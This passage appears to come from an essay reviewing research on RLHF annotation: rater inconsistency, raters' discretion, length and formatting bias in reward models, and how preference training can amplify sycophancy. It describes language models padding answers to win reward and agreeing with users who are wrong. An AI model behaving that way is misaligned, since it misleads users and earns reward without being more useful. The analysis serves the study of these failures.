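The most prominent result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed a substitute for a retest. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

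$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as among prompts picked at random. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. They drew from all raters, from only the more consistent half, and from only the less consistent half.

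The details in the paper's appendix don't clearly support the 18.6%. Using only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and using only the less consistent raters reversed it for 11. Together that makes 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure may add the results of two opposite filters. It may also refer to a smaller set of prompts.

A more serious problem is that the ratio can make raters with good judgment look inconsistent. Suppose one rater gives about 90 to every prompt that mentions weapons, while another gives 20 to a question about medieval swords and 95 to a request for bomb-making instructions. Only the first looks consistent by this measure, though the second has thought harder about what each prompt asks. Raters who judge by theme, like the first, may also give higher scores overall, which could account for some of the 13-point difference.

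The choice of prompts also affects how much ratings differ. Li and colleagues favored borderline cases, aiming for 64% of prompts to fall at the three middle levels of an 11-level scale. When opinion is evenly divided, changing a few raters can reverse the majority, so we should expect fewer reversals in a dataset with more clear-cut cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

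Li and colleagues instead interpret disagreement in the same data as evidence that people hold different values. They found that people who had experienced more online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. But the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, or 7% when the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from values the questionnaires missed, unstable judgments or different understandings of "harmful".

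### Choices that go against a list of principles

A retest compares raters' choices with their own earlier ones. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) instead compared raters' choices with a list of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful". They borrow the idea of discretion from law, where a judge has to decide cases that the rules leave open. Raters similarly have some discretion in deciding which answer is better.

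For each pair of answers, Buyl and colleagues worked out which answer, if either, each principle favored. When principles favor different answers, the rater has to decide which principle matters more. When no principle favors either answer, the rater is free to choose. When at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other, the researchers call this a consensus, and a rater who goes against it has made an arbitrary choice.

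Among pairs with a consensus, 28.9% of choices in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF were arbitrary by this definition, as were 14.4% of the overall preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%.

The raters had never seen the 21 principles, however. Buyl and colleagues took them from *Collective Constitutional AI*, a separate project, because neither dataset came with a full list. Anthropic had told the HH-RLHF raters to rely largely on their own sense of what was harmful. A rater could therefore follow the instructions well and still make choices that count as arbitrary.

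In the PKU data, for example, raters also judged helpfulness separately, and had to consider only how well an answer dealt with the prompt. Their helpfulness choices were arbitrary 20% of the time by this measure, but most of the principles concern harm, fairness and rights, which these raters had been told to ignore.

A consensus can also rest on a single principle. The list includes a principle against giving official professional advice. If that principle favors a vague answer to a medical question and the other 20 are neutral, a rater who prefers the informative answer has chosen arbitrarily.

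OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answer each principle favored. When the researchers also asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer, it went against the consensus in only 0.65% of the HH-RLHF cases where it had a preference, which is expected because it was being compared with its own judgments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3% and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the raters' 28.9% may therefore be disagreement with GPT-4o and not with the principles. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even deciding whether an answer follows one principle can require discretion.

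The researchers trained two reward models on the HH-RLHF choices. These models went against the consensus in about 22% of cases, less often than the raters did. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, so the difference may reflect the raters' wavering and inattention. The remaining 22% is more likely to come from something many raters shared, such as a common interpretation of "harmful", or from a systematic difference between the raters and GPT-4o.

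*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) mainly argues that even a clear principle doesn't determine how to apply it, so someone has to judge which facts matter in a particular case. For example, two raters may both read "helpful" as giving people what they need and no more, but disagree about how much a tired stranger needs to know about sleep. Razeghi's suggestion that arbitrary choices are cases of misreading or ignoring the principles is less convincing. It can't be right for these datasets, because nobody showed the raters the principles.

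### When a rater's own reading is a mistake

Calling a reading divergent assumes that the developer's meaning is the right one. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether it is depends on why the developer is asking people.

A developer may use raters to extend its own judgment to cases it has no time to consider. In that case, raters should answer as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them when they don't. A rater who picks the long sleep plan because they take "helpful" to mean "detailed" has made a mistake, even if most people would agree.

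Raters may instead supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. The developer then wants their independent opinions and has reason to take surprising ones seriously. A sleep doctor who prefers the long plan because it contains better advice gives the developer useful information. But a rating is still poor evidence if the rater interprets the question differently from the developer. If a rater is asked what helps people sleep but judges which text is more detailed, the rating is evidence about detail rather than sleep.

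Under Coyne's third model, raters have authority. They act as a kind of small legislature, and their decisions count because they represent the public, whether or not the developer thinks they are correct. This model gives raters the most freedom to decide what a word should cover, but Coyne writes that their view of "harmful" must still be a reasonable view of harmfulness and not of something else.

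These roles call for different ways to check the data. If raters extend the developer's judgment, it makes sense to compare their answers with the developer's own. Agreement among raters is also a useful sign in that case, and when raters supply evidence about facts. It is a poor measure of quality when raters are meant to represent a population that disagrees, because a developer who removes dissenters also removes the disagreement they wanted to learn about.

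Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension because OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters for agreement with the researchers. Anthropic's 2022 project looks more like a search for evidence, because its researchers let raters interpret the words themselves and hoped for the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne thinks the Slack channel for discussing hard cases worked against that aim because it mixed the researchers' judgments with the raters'.

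Vague instructions can leave raters unsure which role they have. Coyne gives the example of OpenAI, which asked raters to make sure that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply company policy, personal judgment or community standards. Raters may then apply different standards, and Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement is often low. The example is a little unfair, because OpenAI went on to define all three words in its instructions. But OpenAI also told raters to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive themselves, which brings raters' personal preferences into a project meant to reproduce the researchers' preferences.

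Coyne recommends dividing broad criteria into parts and choosing the raters' role in each. Companies may decide the style of their own products, so raters should apply the developer's judgment on style. Evidence should settle whether a stated drug dose is correct. People with authority to speak for the public should decide whether a model takes a stance on a political controversy or refuses to answer. On this view, a rater who rewards length after the developer has asked for brevity is wrong, but a representative group that prefers refusals on political questions may not be wrong, even if the developer disagrees. Anthropic's raters in 2022 could not claim to speak for the public, because a few people had produced most of the early data.

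## "Helpful" and the preference for longer answers

Language models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. Raters may have caused this by taking "helpful" to mean "long and detailed", or by letting length sway them without noticing. They may also have picked longer answers because those answers were better. A reward model can also give length more weight than the raters whose choices it was trained on.

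### A reward for length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how much of the benefit of RLHF came from length. They used Llama-7B, a small early model, and three datasets of "helpfulness" preferences. Only one, WebGPT, came from paid raters, who compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a program generated both answers, prompting for a worse one by, for example, asking for unhelpful output.

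The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset and then used it to train the language model. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) to 230. To see whether the answers had also improved in other ways, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

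They then replaced the reward model with a formula that considers only length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when an answer is exactly the target length, which was set to 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, compared answers from the model trained on this reward with its answers from before RLHF.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
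|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the preferences | Paid raters | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Wins after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Rewarding a model only for the length of its answers worked about as well as using the learned reward model. But the judges were language models, which may favor long answers themselves, so people might have rated the results lower.

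The training on length also changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the trained model's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it had to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

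### How much of the preference came from raters

WebGPT's raters preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. We would get the same result if length decided about 11 in 100 comparisons and had no effect on the rest. The reward model trained on their choices depended on length much more. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers no longer had an advantage, the correlation between reward and length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model had apparently learned little from the raters apart from their slight preference for longer answers.

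Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference for longer answers into a strong one, even when the reward model is accurate. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 58% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a score higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. That difference accurately reflects the raters' choices, but reinforcement learning maximizes the score instead of reproducing the 58-to-42 split, so it will favor the longer answer every time unless the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents it.

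Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, report that raters chose the longer answer in 58% of their test pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset. They trained two ordinary reward models on other pairs from the dataset. Both models matched the raters' choice in about 81% of the pairs where the raters had chosen the longer answer, but where the raters had chosen the shorter one, one model matched them in 57% and the other in 48%. The reward models therefore gave the longer answer the higher score in roughly 65% and 69% of all pairs. The raters were 8 points above an even split and the reward models 15 to 19 points above it, so on this measure the raters' preference accounts for about half of the reward models' preference for longer answers.

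*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) also found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. People made the choices in only some of these datasets, although the paper calls the pattern a bias in human labeling. WebGPT and HelpSteer came from hired raters, the LMSYS arena data from users of a public website, and SHP from votes on Reddit. Three more are mixtures of other datasets. In the remaining seven, the preferences came mostly from AI systems or from the way someone built the pairs. In the collection's version of Anthropic's data, GPT-4's answers replace the ones that raters chose. This finding is good evidence that reward models learn from data that favors length, but weaker evidence that raters favor it.

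Average lengths can also hide a preference for longer answers. In the human preference data examined in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Raters who often prefer a slightly longer answer and occasionally reject a very long one could produce a difference this small.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared raters with reward models by showing both the same pairs of answers. For each of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, GPT-4o wrote a longer and a shorter version of an answer, with instructions to change nothing else. Three people recruited on Prolific judged each pair. They preferred the longer version only 33.7% of the time, so these raters didn't favor length for its own sake. Four reward models, trained on a large collection of other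 people's preferences, did favor it and scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time on average.

The final stage of training can increase length further. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a language model trained with a reward model whose English data favored longer answers. The language model's answers became much longer than those in the reward model's data. A second language model, trained with a reward model built on multilingual data, came to write slightly shorter answers. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lengthen answers, and the preferences in the data matter.

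### Lists, headings and bold type

Reward models' scores match people's preferences much more closely on formatting. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o restructure an answer, usually as a list, the models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with a list won 65.5% of the comparisons in which only one answer had a list. The preference may have been stronger in the experiment because formatting was the main difference between the answers, so people were more likely to notice it.

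Formatting matters less when two answers also differ in many other ways. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The voters are unpaid users, and nobody gives them a definition of "helpful". The researchers estimated that an answer's odds of winning rose by 19.0% when it had one standard deviation more bold type than the other answer, which is a typical difference between two answers. The increase was 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists. With a 19.0% increase in odds, the answer with more bold type would win an otherwise even contest about 54% of the time.

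Long answers also tend to contain more formatting, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. When the researchers added length to the analysis, greater length raised the odds by 8.3%. Once they also added measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, the figure for bold type fell to 11.0% and the figure for lists fell to 1.7%, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a clearer link between length and PRISM's 100-point scores. They compared answers to the same prompt and controlled for the model that wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, and a similar increase in lists and headings added 1.93 points. Length had a larger effect than any other feature they measured, including how closely the answer's wording matched the topic of the prompt (3.69 points).

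### When the longer answer is better

A rater who prefers longer answers may be applying "helpful" as the developer intended. If someone asks how to sleep better, an answer that covers caffeine, light and noise will usually be longer and more useful than one that covers only caffeine. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects raters' preferences mostly because longer answers carry more information.

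To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 judge different kinds of answers against its own ordinary ones. Answers that repeated the same text three times lost more often than they won, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be detailed won more often than ordinary ones.

GPT-4 may not judge as people do, so the researchers also asked 25 people who work in the tech industry. These people preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, and concise answers to ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. When the researchers replaced the ordinary answers with ones closer in length to the answers under test, the preference for detailed answers fell to 56.0% and the preference for concise answers rose to 29.6%. This is consistent with length, or the information that comes with it, producing much of the difference, but the comparison can't separate the two.

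Length also seems to matter less as answers get longer. In the French votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a typical difference in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% when the answers were shorter than the median, but by only 6.3% when they were longer. Zhao and colleagues found a similar curve in a reward model's scores, which rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then leveled off. A reward model in *PIKA* (2025), which scored answers of around 5,000 characters, gave the longest of five answers the highest score for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% by chance. This fits the idea that people want information, since a second sentence usually adds more than a twentieth paragraph does. But a superficial preference for length could fade too, because people may not notice whether an answer has 700 words or 800.

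If length and formatting only distracted voters, correcting for them should bring a ranking of models closer to the results of tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes how models perform on many benchmarks. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and correcting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.64. These results give no sign that the corrections removed only bias, and the corrections may also have removed some real differences in quality.

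Raters could therefore all read "helpful" correctly, and a model trained on their choices could still pad its answers. In ordinary comparisons, the longer answer often contains more of what the user needs, so raters have good reason to choose it. Length may be easier for the reward model to detect than usefulness, so it may reward length instead. Reinforcement learning can then make answers longer without making them more useful. I think this explains the results of Bharadwaj and colleagues better than a widespread misreading of "helpful" among raters would, because people in their experiment mostly rejected the longer versions.

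### A cup holds 16 tablespoons

To find out whether raters value length itself, a test has to vary the number of words and keep everything else the same: the facts, their accuracy, the tone, the difficulty of the vocabulary and the formatting. Each answer should also appear equally often on the left and on the right.

It is difficult to isolate the effect of length. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite both versions, so neither had the advantage of being an original. But in their sample pair, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one that also recommended at least 30 minutes a day and mentioned cortisol. The longer version was also stiffer, with phrases like "muscular fortification", so people who rejected it may have disliked the prose more than the length.

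Suppose a user asks a simpler question, such as how many tablespoons are in a US cup. The short answer is "A US cup holds 16 tablespoons." A padded answer uses 200 words to remark that accurate measuring matters in cooking, repeat the question, give the number twice in different words and summarize. It adds no new information, such as the number of teaspoons in a tablespoon. OpenAI's published instructions warned against rambling, so by that standard the short answer is more helpful.

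Suppose 35 of 100 raters pick the padded answer, and 25 of them pick it again a week later. Some raters may be choosing at random, while others have a steady preference. If *c* raters toss a coin each time and *s* always pick the padded answer, then

$$s + \frac{c}{2} = 35 \qquad s + \frac{c}{4} = 25$$

so *c* is 40 and *s* is 15. Only 15 raters consistently prefer the padded answer, and the other 20 votes for it on the first day were luck.

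A third answer would help to explain those 15 choices. It would also have 200 words, but would use them for things a cook might need, such as the number of tablespoons in half a cup and the equivalent in milliliters. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" should prefer this answer to the short one, and the short one to the padded one. A rater who picks the longer answer both times is responding to length. The developer could then ask these raters to underline any information the padded answer adds. Those who find none and change their minds were probably swayed by length. Those who find none and still call the padded answer more helpful may believe that a helpful answer should be long. The developer can show them its own definition of "helpful" to see whether they switch.

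If nearly all raters pass this test, new instructions won't reduce padding much, but different training data might. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained their reward models further on 1,000 pairs in which the answer raters had chosen beat a lengthened version of a rejected answer. The models' preference for longer versions fell by 15 points, to about 45%, without any change to the raters' instructions.

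### What people write about detail

People's comments can show whether they know they want detail. After each PRISM conversation, participants could comment on it, typically in about 25 words. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to search these comments and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, while 7% had asked for shorter ones. They also found that 32% had praised detail and 12% brevity.

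The real shares are probably higher, because the rules found only about a fifth of the requests about length that a person found in a sample of the comments. They were especially likely to miss indirect requests, such as a wish for more examples. About a quarter of the requests they flagged were mistakes.

The people who asked for more detail had evidently noticed length. They might have made up the reason after choosing, but the comments also predicted later ratings. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight afterwards, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more. By a rough extrapolation, someone who asked for brevity in every conversation would give a longer answer no extra points.

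Participants also scored possible reasons for their choice, such as that the answer was helpful or that it was factual and informative. These scores closely tracked how they rated the answer on the same quality, but were almost unrelated to how much longer it was than the alternatives. Yet participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with more lists and headings as more helpful. Someone can therefore sincerely say they chose an answer because it was informative, without realizing that its length helped make it seem so.

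A request for more detail shows what a person wanted from an answer, not what they take "helpful" to mean. Written justifications from raters who had to apply a stated criterion would be better evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues required a justification for every choice, about 300 of them for length alone. But they asked only which answer people preferred, and in their paper they analyzed the choices without the justifications.

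## "Helpful" and the preference for agreement

Language models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, praise an essay because the user wrote it, or abandon a correct answer when someone questions it. Researchers call this sycophancy. They often explain that raters find an answer more helpful when it agrees with the user, and that models learn to agree from the raters' choices. This explanation is hard to test because an answer ought to agree with a user who is right.

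### Whose opinion the answer agrees with

The raters behind HH-RLHF wrote their own messages to the model, so if one of the two answers endorsed an opinion in the message, it agreed with the person rating it. InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to customers' prompts, so an answer could flatter a customer without agreeing with anything the rater believed.

People who judge answers to their own messages have two extra reasons to pick the one that agrees with them. They may enjoy hearing that they are right, and they already believe what they claimed, so an answer that repeats it looks accurate to them. Someone judging a stranger's conversation has the second reason only if they share the stranger's belief. But the person who wrote the message also knows whether "Is my essay any good?" was a request for criticism or for encouragement, which a stranger can only guess.

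*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which people who talked with sycophantic models rated the answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the models again. Like Anthropic's raters, these people judged their own conversations, but Anthropic's raters didn't always mean what they typed. A rater who followed the suggestion to ask why machine screws matter when cooking pasta knew that they don't, so an answer that accepted the premise agreed with the question but not with what the rater believed.

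A developer could separate these reasons by showing the same two answers to three groups: the people who wrote the prompts, strangers who share their opinion, and strangers who don't. If the prompt writers choose the agreeable answer more often than like-minded strangers do, they probably like being agreed with. If the prompt writers and like-minded strangers choose alike but the other strangers don't, the shared opinion is a better explanation. If all three groups favor the agreeable answer, they may be reading "helpful" differently, as including taking the user's side.

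### Twenty-three features of an answer

The best-known evidence about raters comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices:

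$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

Here φ_i is +1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are level. The researchers wanted to estimate α_i, the weight of each feature, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. They used Bayesian regression, which meant assuming at the start that each weight was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then using the raters' choices to work out a range of plausible values. The fitted model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in comparisons that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same dataset.

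Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. This was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice, but no feature of an answer had a large effect. The strongest raised the probability of an answer being chosen from 50% to about 56%. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers, so the two effects work against each other when the user is wrong.

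The estimates for single features are less certain than the overall pattern. GPT-4 had judged agreement with what the user stated separately from agreement with what the user implied. Their effects were hard to separate in the regression, where a higher estimate for one tended to go with a lower estimate for the other, so Sharma and colleagues reported only the combined effect. The ranking of features also depended on the details of the analysis, and in some versions an authoritative tone predicted choices better than agreement did.

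A bigger problem is that the feature covers much more than flattery. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, lentil stew agrees with their preferences better than roast chicken does, and any developer would want raters to choose the stew. A separate feature for relevance may account for some cases like this, but the estimate for agreement probably still mixes doing what users ask with telling them they are right.

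### What training does with a slight preference

As with length, training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how this happens under the standard training objective. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with a false claim have one reward, r_agree, and all answers that correct it have another, r_correct. The best solution to the objective is then

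$$\text{odds of agreeing after training} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta (r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

where β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weaker. A 56-to-44 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If β is 10, a model that agreed with a false claim half the time before training will agree 92% of the time afterwards. A model that agreed only 1% of the time will reach about 10%.

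Training makes this kind of sycophancy worse only if agreeing answers get higher rewards on prompts where the user is wrong. On those prompts, the reward for truthfulness counts against agreeing answers. If it outweighs the reward for agreement, the same formula predicts that sycophancy will fall. Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward gaps in favor of agreement were common but did not occur on every prompt.

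Results from real training are mixed too. In one test, Sharma and colleagues asked models to analyze famous poems that the user had credited to the wrong poet. When they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, the answers repeated the user's mistake less often. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model began to repeat the mistake more often.

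Models can also be sycophantic before they learn from any comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After instruction tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine combinations of model and measure, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The preferred answers in these models' training data still scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so the data favored agreement somewhat. Raters may also have had an indirect influence, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data.

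### Gentle answers to personal problems

Requests for personal advice seldom have a correct answer to check against, so in *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at whether answers went too far in protecting the user's self-image. They developed a set of measures called ELEPHANT and applied four of them to 1,404 requests for advice from three preference datasets. About two thirds of the requests came from PRISM, whose participants scored answers in their own conversations.

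Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer offered emotional validation (reassurance and empathy without criticism) and whether it used indirect language, such as "you might consider". They also used it to judge whether the answer recommended only coping or reflection instead of steps to change the situation, and whether it accepted the assumptions in the user's question. Preferred answers offered emotional validation and used indirect language more often, but the researchers found no difference on the other two measures.

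The two measures that differed are mostly about how an answer addresses the user, while the two that didn't are about what it recommends or accepts. Someone in a bad relationship may prefer an answer that begins with sympathy and makes its suggestions gently, but be equally happy whether it suggests leaving or a calm talk. So I think these results are better evidence that people like gentle answers than that they like agreement, though they don't rule out a preference for agreement. In a separate test of eight models, answers accepted the user's assumptions 90% of the time. If the answers in the preference datasets were similar, people could rarely choose between one that accepted the assumptions and one that challenged them.

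A later version of this work, which covers four datasets, also finds higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred answers, but the differences are small (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization*).

### When the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied warranted and unwarranted agreement with users' claims separately. They used HH-RLHF and two newer datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena contains votes from visitors to a website that compares two models' answers, and Community Alignment contains choices among four answers by people in five countries. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, identified conversations in which the user had made a claim and classified the claim as valid, invalid, contested or something else. It also scored how agreeable each answer was, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit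 validation.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers | 18,060 | 12,759 | 32,891 |
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap between more and less agreeable, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
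| Gap for contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is about as strong as the preference for longer answers, which won 58% of the time in another sample of the dataset. Neither figure controls for other differences between the answers. For example, when the user's claim is valid, the less agreeable answer may have lost because it was wrong.

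Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak, varies between datasets, and is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. HH-RLHF fits this fairly well, since its gap is much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But the largest gap in the table is in Chatbot Arena, for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. US raters in Community Alignment also favored agreeable answers more when a factual claim was invalid (+10.1 points) than when it was valid (+3.4), although the first figure comes from only 375 pairs.

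The researchers also marked each answer that failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. In HH-RLHF, only the preferred answer had this fault in 8.8% of pairs, and only the rejected answer had it in 6.4%. They regard this difference as slight, but in the other 84.8% of pairs either both answers had the fault or neither did, so raters could not choose on that basis. When only one answer had the fault, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and about 50% in Community Alignment. On this measure, raters in HH-RLHF favored unwarranted agreement about as much as agreement in general.

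Raters also disliked answers that challenged a user who was right. When only one of the two answers did this, raters preferred it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF and 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena. A model could therefore learn both to defer to users who are wrong and to stop contradicting users who are right from the same ratings.

These figures depend on a language model's judgment of who was right. On a test set of 299 answers, its judgment matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. The preference datasets were harder to grade. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other models, any two of the three models agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, in only 54% to 61% of answer pairs. The overall gap was positive in all three datasets with every grading model, so it is more trustworthy than the breakdown by type of claim.

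We can't tell from the study how much the rater's role matters. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judged answers to their own questions, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the HH-RLHF raters as acting in a simulated user role and suggest that Community Alignment may have encouraged people to think more about values. But the conversations also differed in subject. Factual claims appeared in 92% of the HH-RLHF examples and 59% of the Community Alignment examples, while users' beliefs about themselves appeared in 13% of the HH-RLHF examples and 37% of the Community Alignment examples.

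### Coffee, a missing brother and a death

Suppose a user writes, "I've stopped drinking coffee after lunch because it was keeping me awake. Is that sensible?" It is, and a helpful answer would say so, perhaps adding that tea and cola also contain caffeine. An answer with an objection invented to seem independent would be worse, and a rater who rejects it understands "helpful" as the developer does.

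Another user writes, "My brother didn't come home last night. I know I have to wait 24 hours before I report him missing, so what should I do until then?" The waiting period is a myth, one of the misconceptions that Sharma and colleagues compiled. A list of ten things to do while waiting would answer the question, but it could delay a search. The helpful answer is that the user should call the police now. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted their models to correct mistakes like this, so a rater who picks the agreeable answer goes against the developers' aims.

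The rater may still have understood "helpful" correctly. Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test whether people would choose a persuasive answer that agreed with a mistaken user or one that explained the mistake. Five raters judged each pair without access to the internet. The misconceptions belonged to an imagined user, so the raters had no opinion at stake unless they shared the misconception. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. One of the harder ones was that the sun looks yellow from space, which many raters may have believed themselves. A rater who believes in the 24-hour rule will likewise think the agreeable answer is both true and helpful.

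Users who are wrong can't easily tell whether an agreeable answer has helped them. Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, with a chatbot supplying further examples. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people often guess something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two. When the chatbot gave random examples that followed the rule, 29.5% of people found it. Only 5.9% did with an ordinary chatbot, and 8.4% with one instructed to give examples that fitted the person's guess. These two chatbots also made people more confident in their guesses. If people had rated the chatbot's help, this added confidence might well have led them to rate it too highly.

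The third user writes, "My mother died in March. I hardly visited her last year. I was a terrible son." He is expressing grief but also judging himself. A helpful answer acknowledges the grief, which fits Anthropic's guidance that someone in a difficult personal situation may want empathy. Agreeing with his judgment would be cruel. A comforting answer might contradict him by saying that regret over missed visits doesn't make someone a terrible son.

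The studies would classify these answers differently. Sharma and colleagues' feature for matching the user's beliefs could favor the cruel answer, because it agrees with him. Cheng and colleagues would probably count the comforting answer as emotional validation, and so as a possible sign of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't count sympathy as a fault unless the answer also endorses a claim it should have questioned. Their approach seems closest to what "helpful" means here. A rater who chooses the comforting answer is rewarding kindness rather than agreement, since that answer disagrees with the user.

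## "Honest" and the pull of a confident tone

A rater who doesn't know that an answer is false can't mark it down for being false, and a confident tone may make them less likely to check. "Honest" is also ambiguous, and some raters may reward a firm, direct answer because they think honesty requires one.

### Four meanings of "honest"

When people call an answer honest, they may mean that it is accurate, that the speaker believes it whether or not it is true, or that it is open about uncertainty, so the listener knows how far to rely on it. They may also mean that it sounds sure, as when someone asks for a "straight answer".

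Suppose a user asks which planet has the most known moons. The answer is Saturn, although Jupiter had the most for a few months in 2023. A model trained on both claims may favour one without being certain.

| What the model writes | Accurate | Sincere | Open about uncertainty | Sounds sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Jupiter." (It leans towards Jupiter.) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
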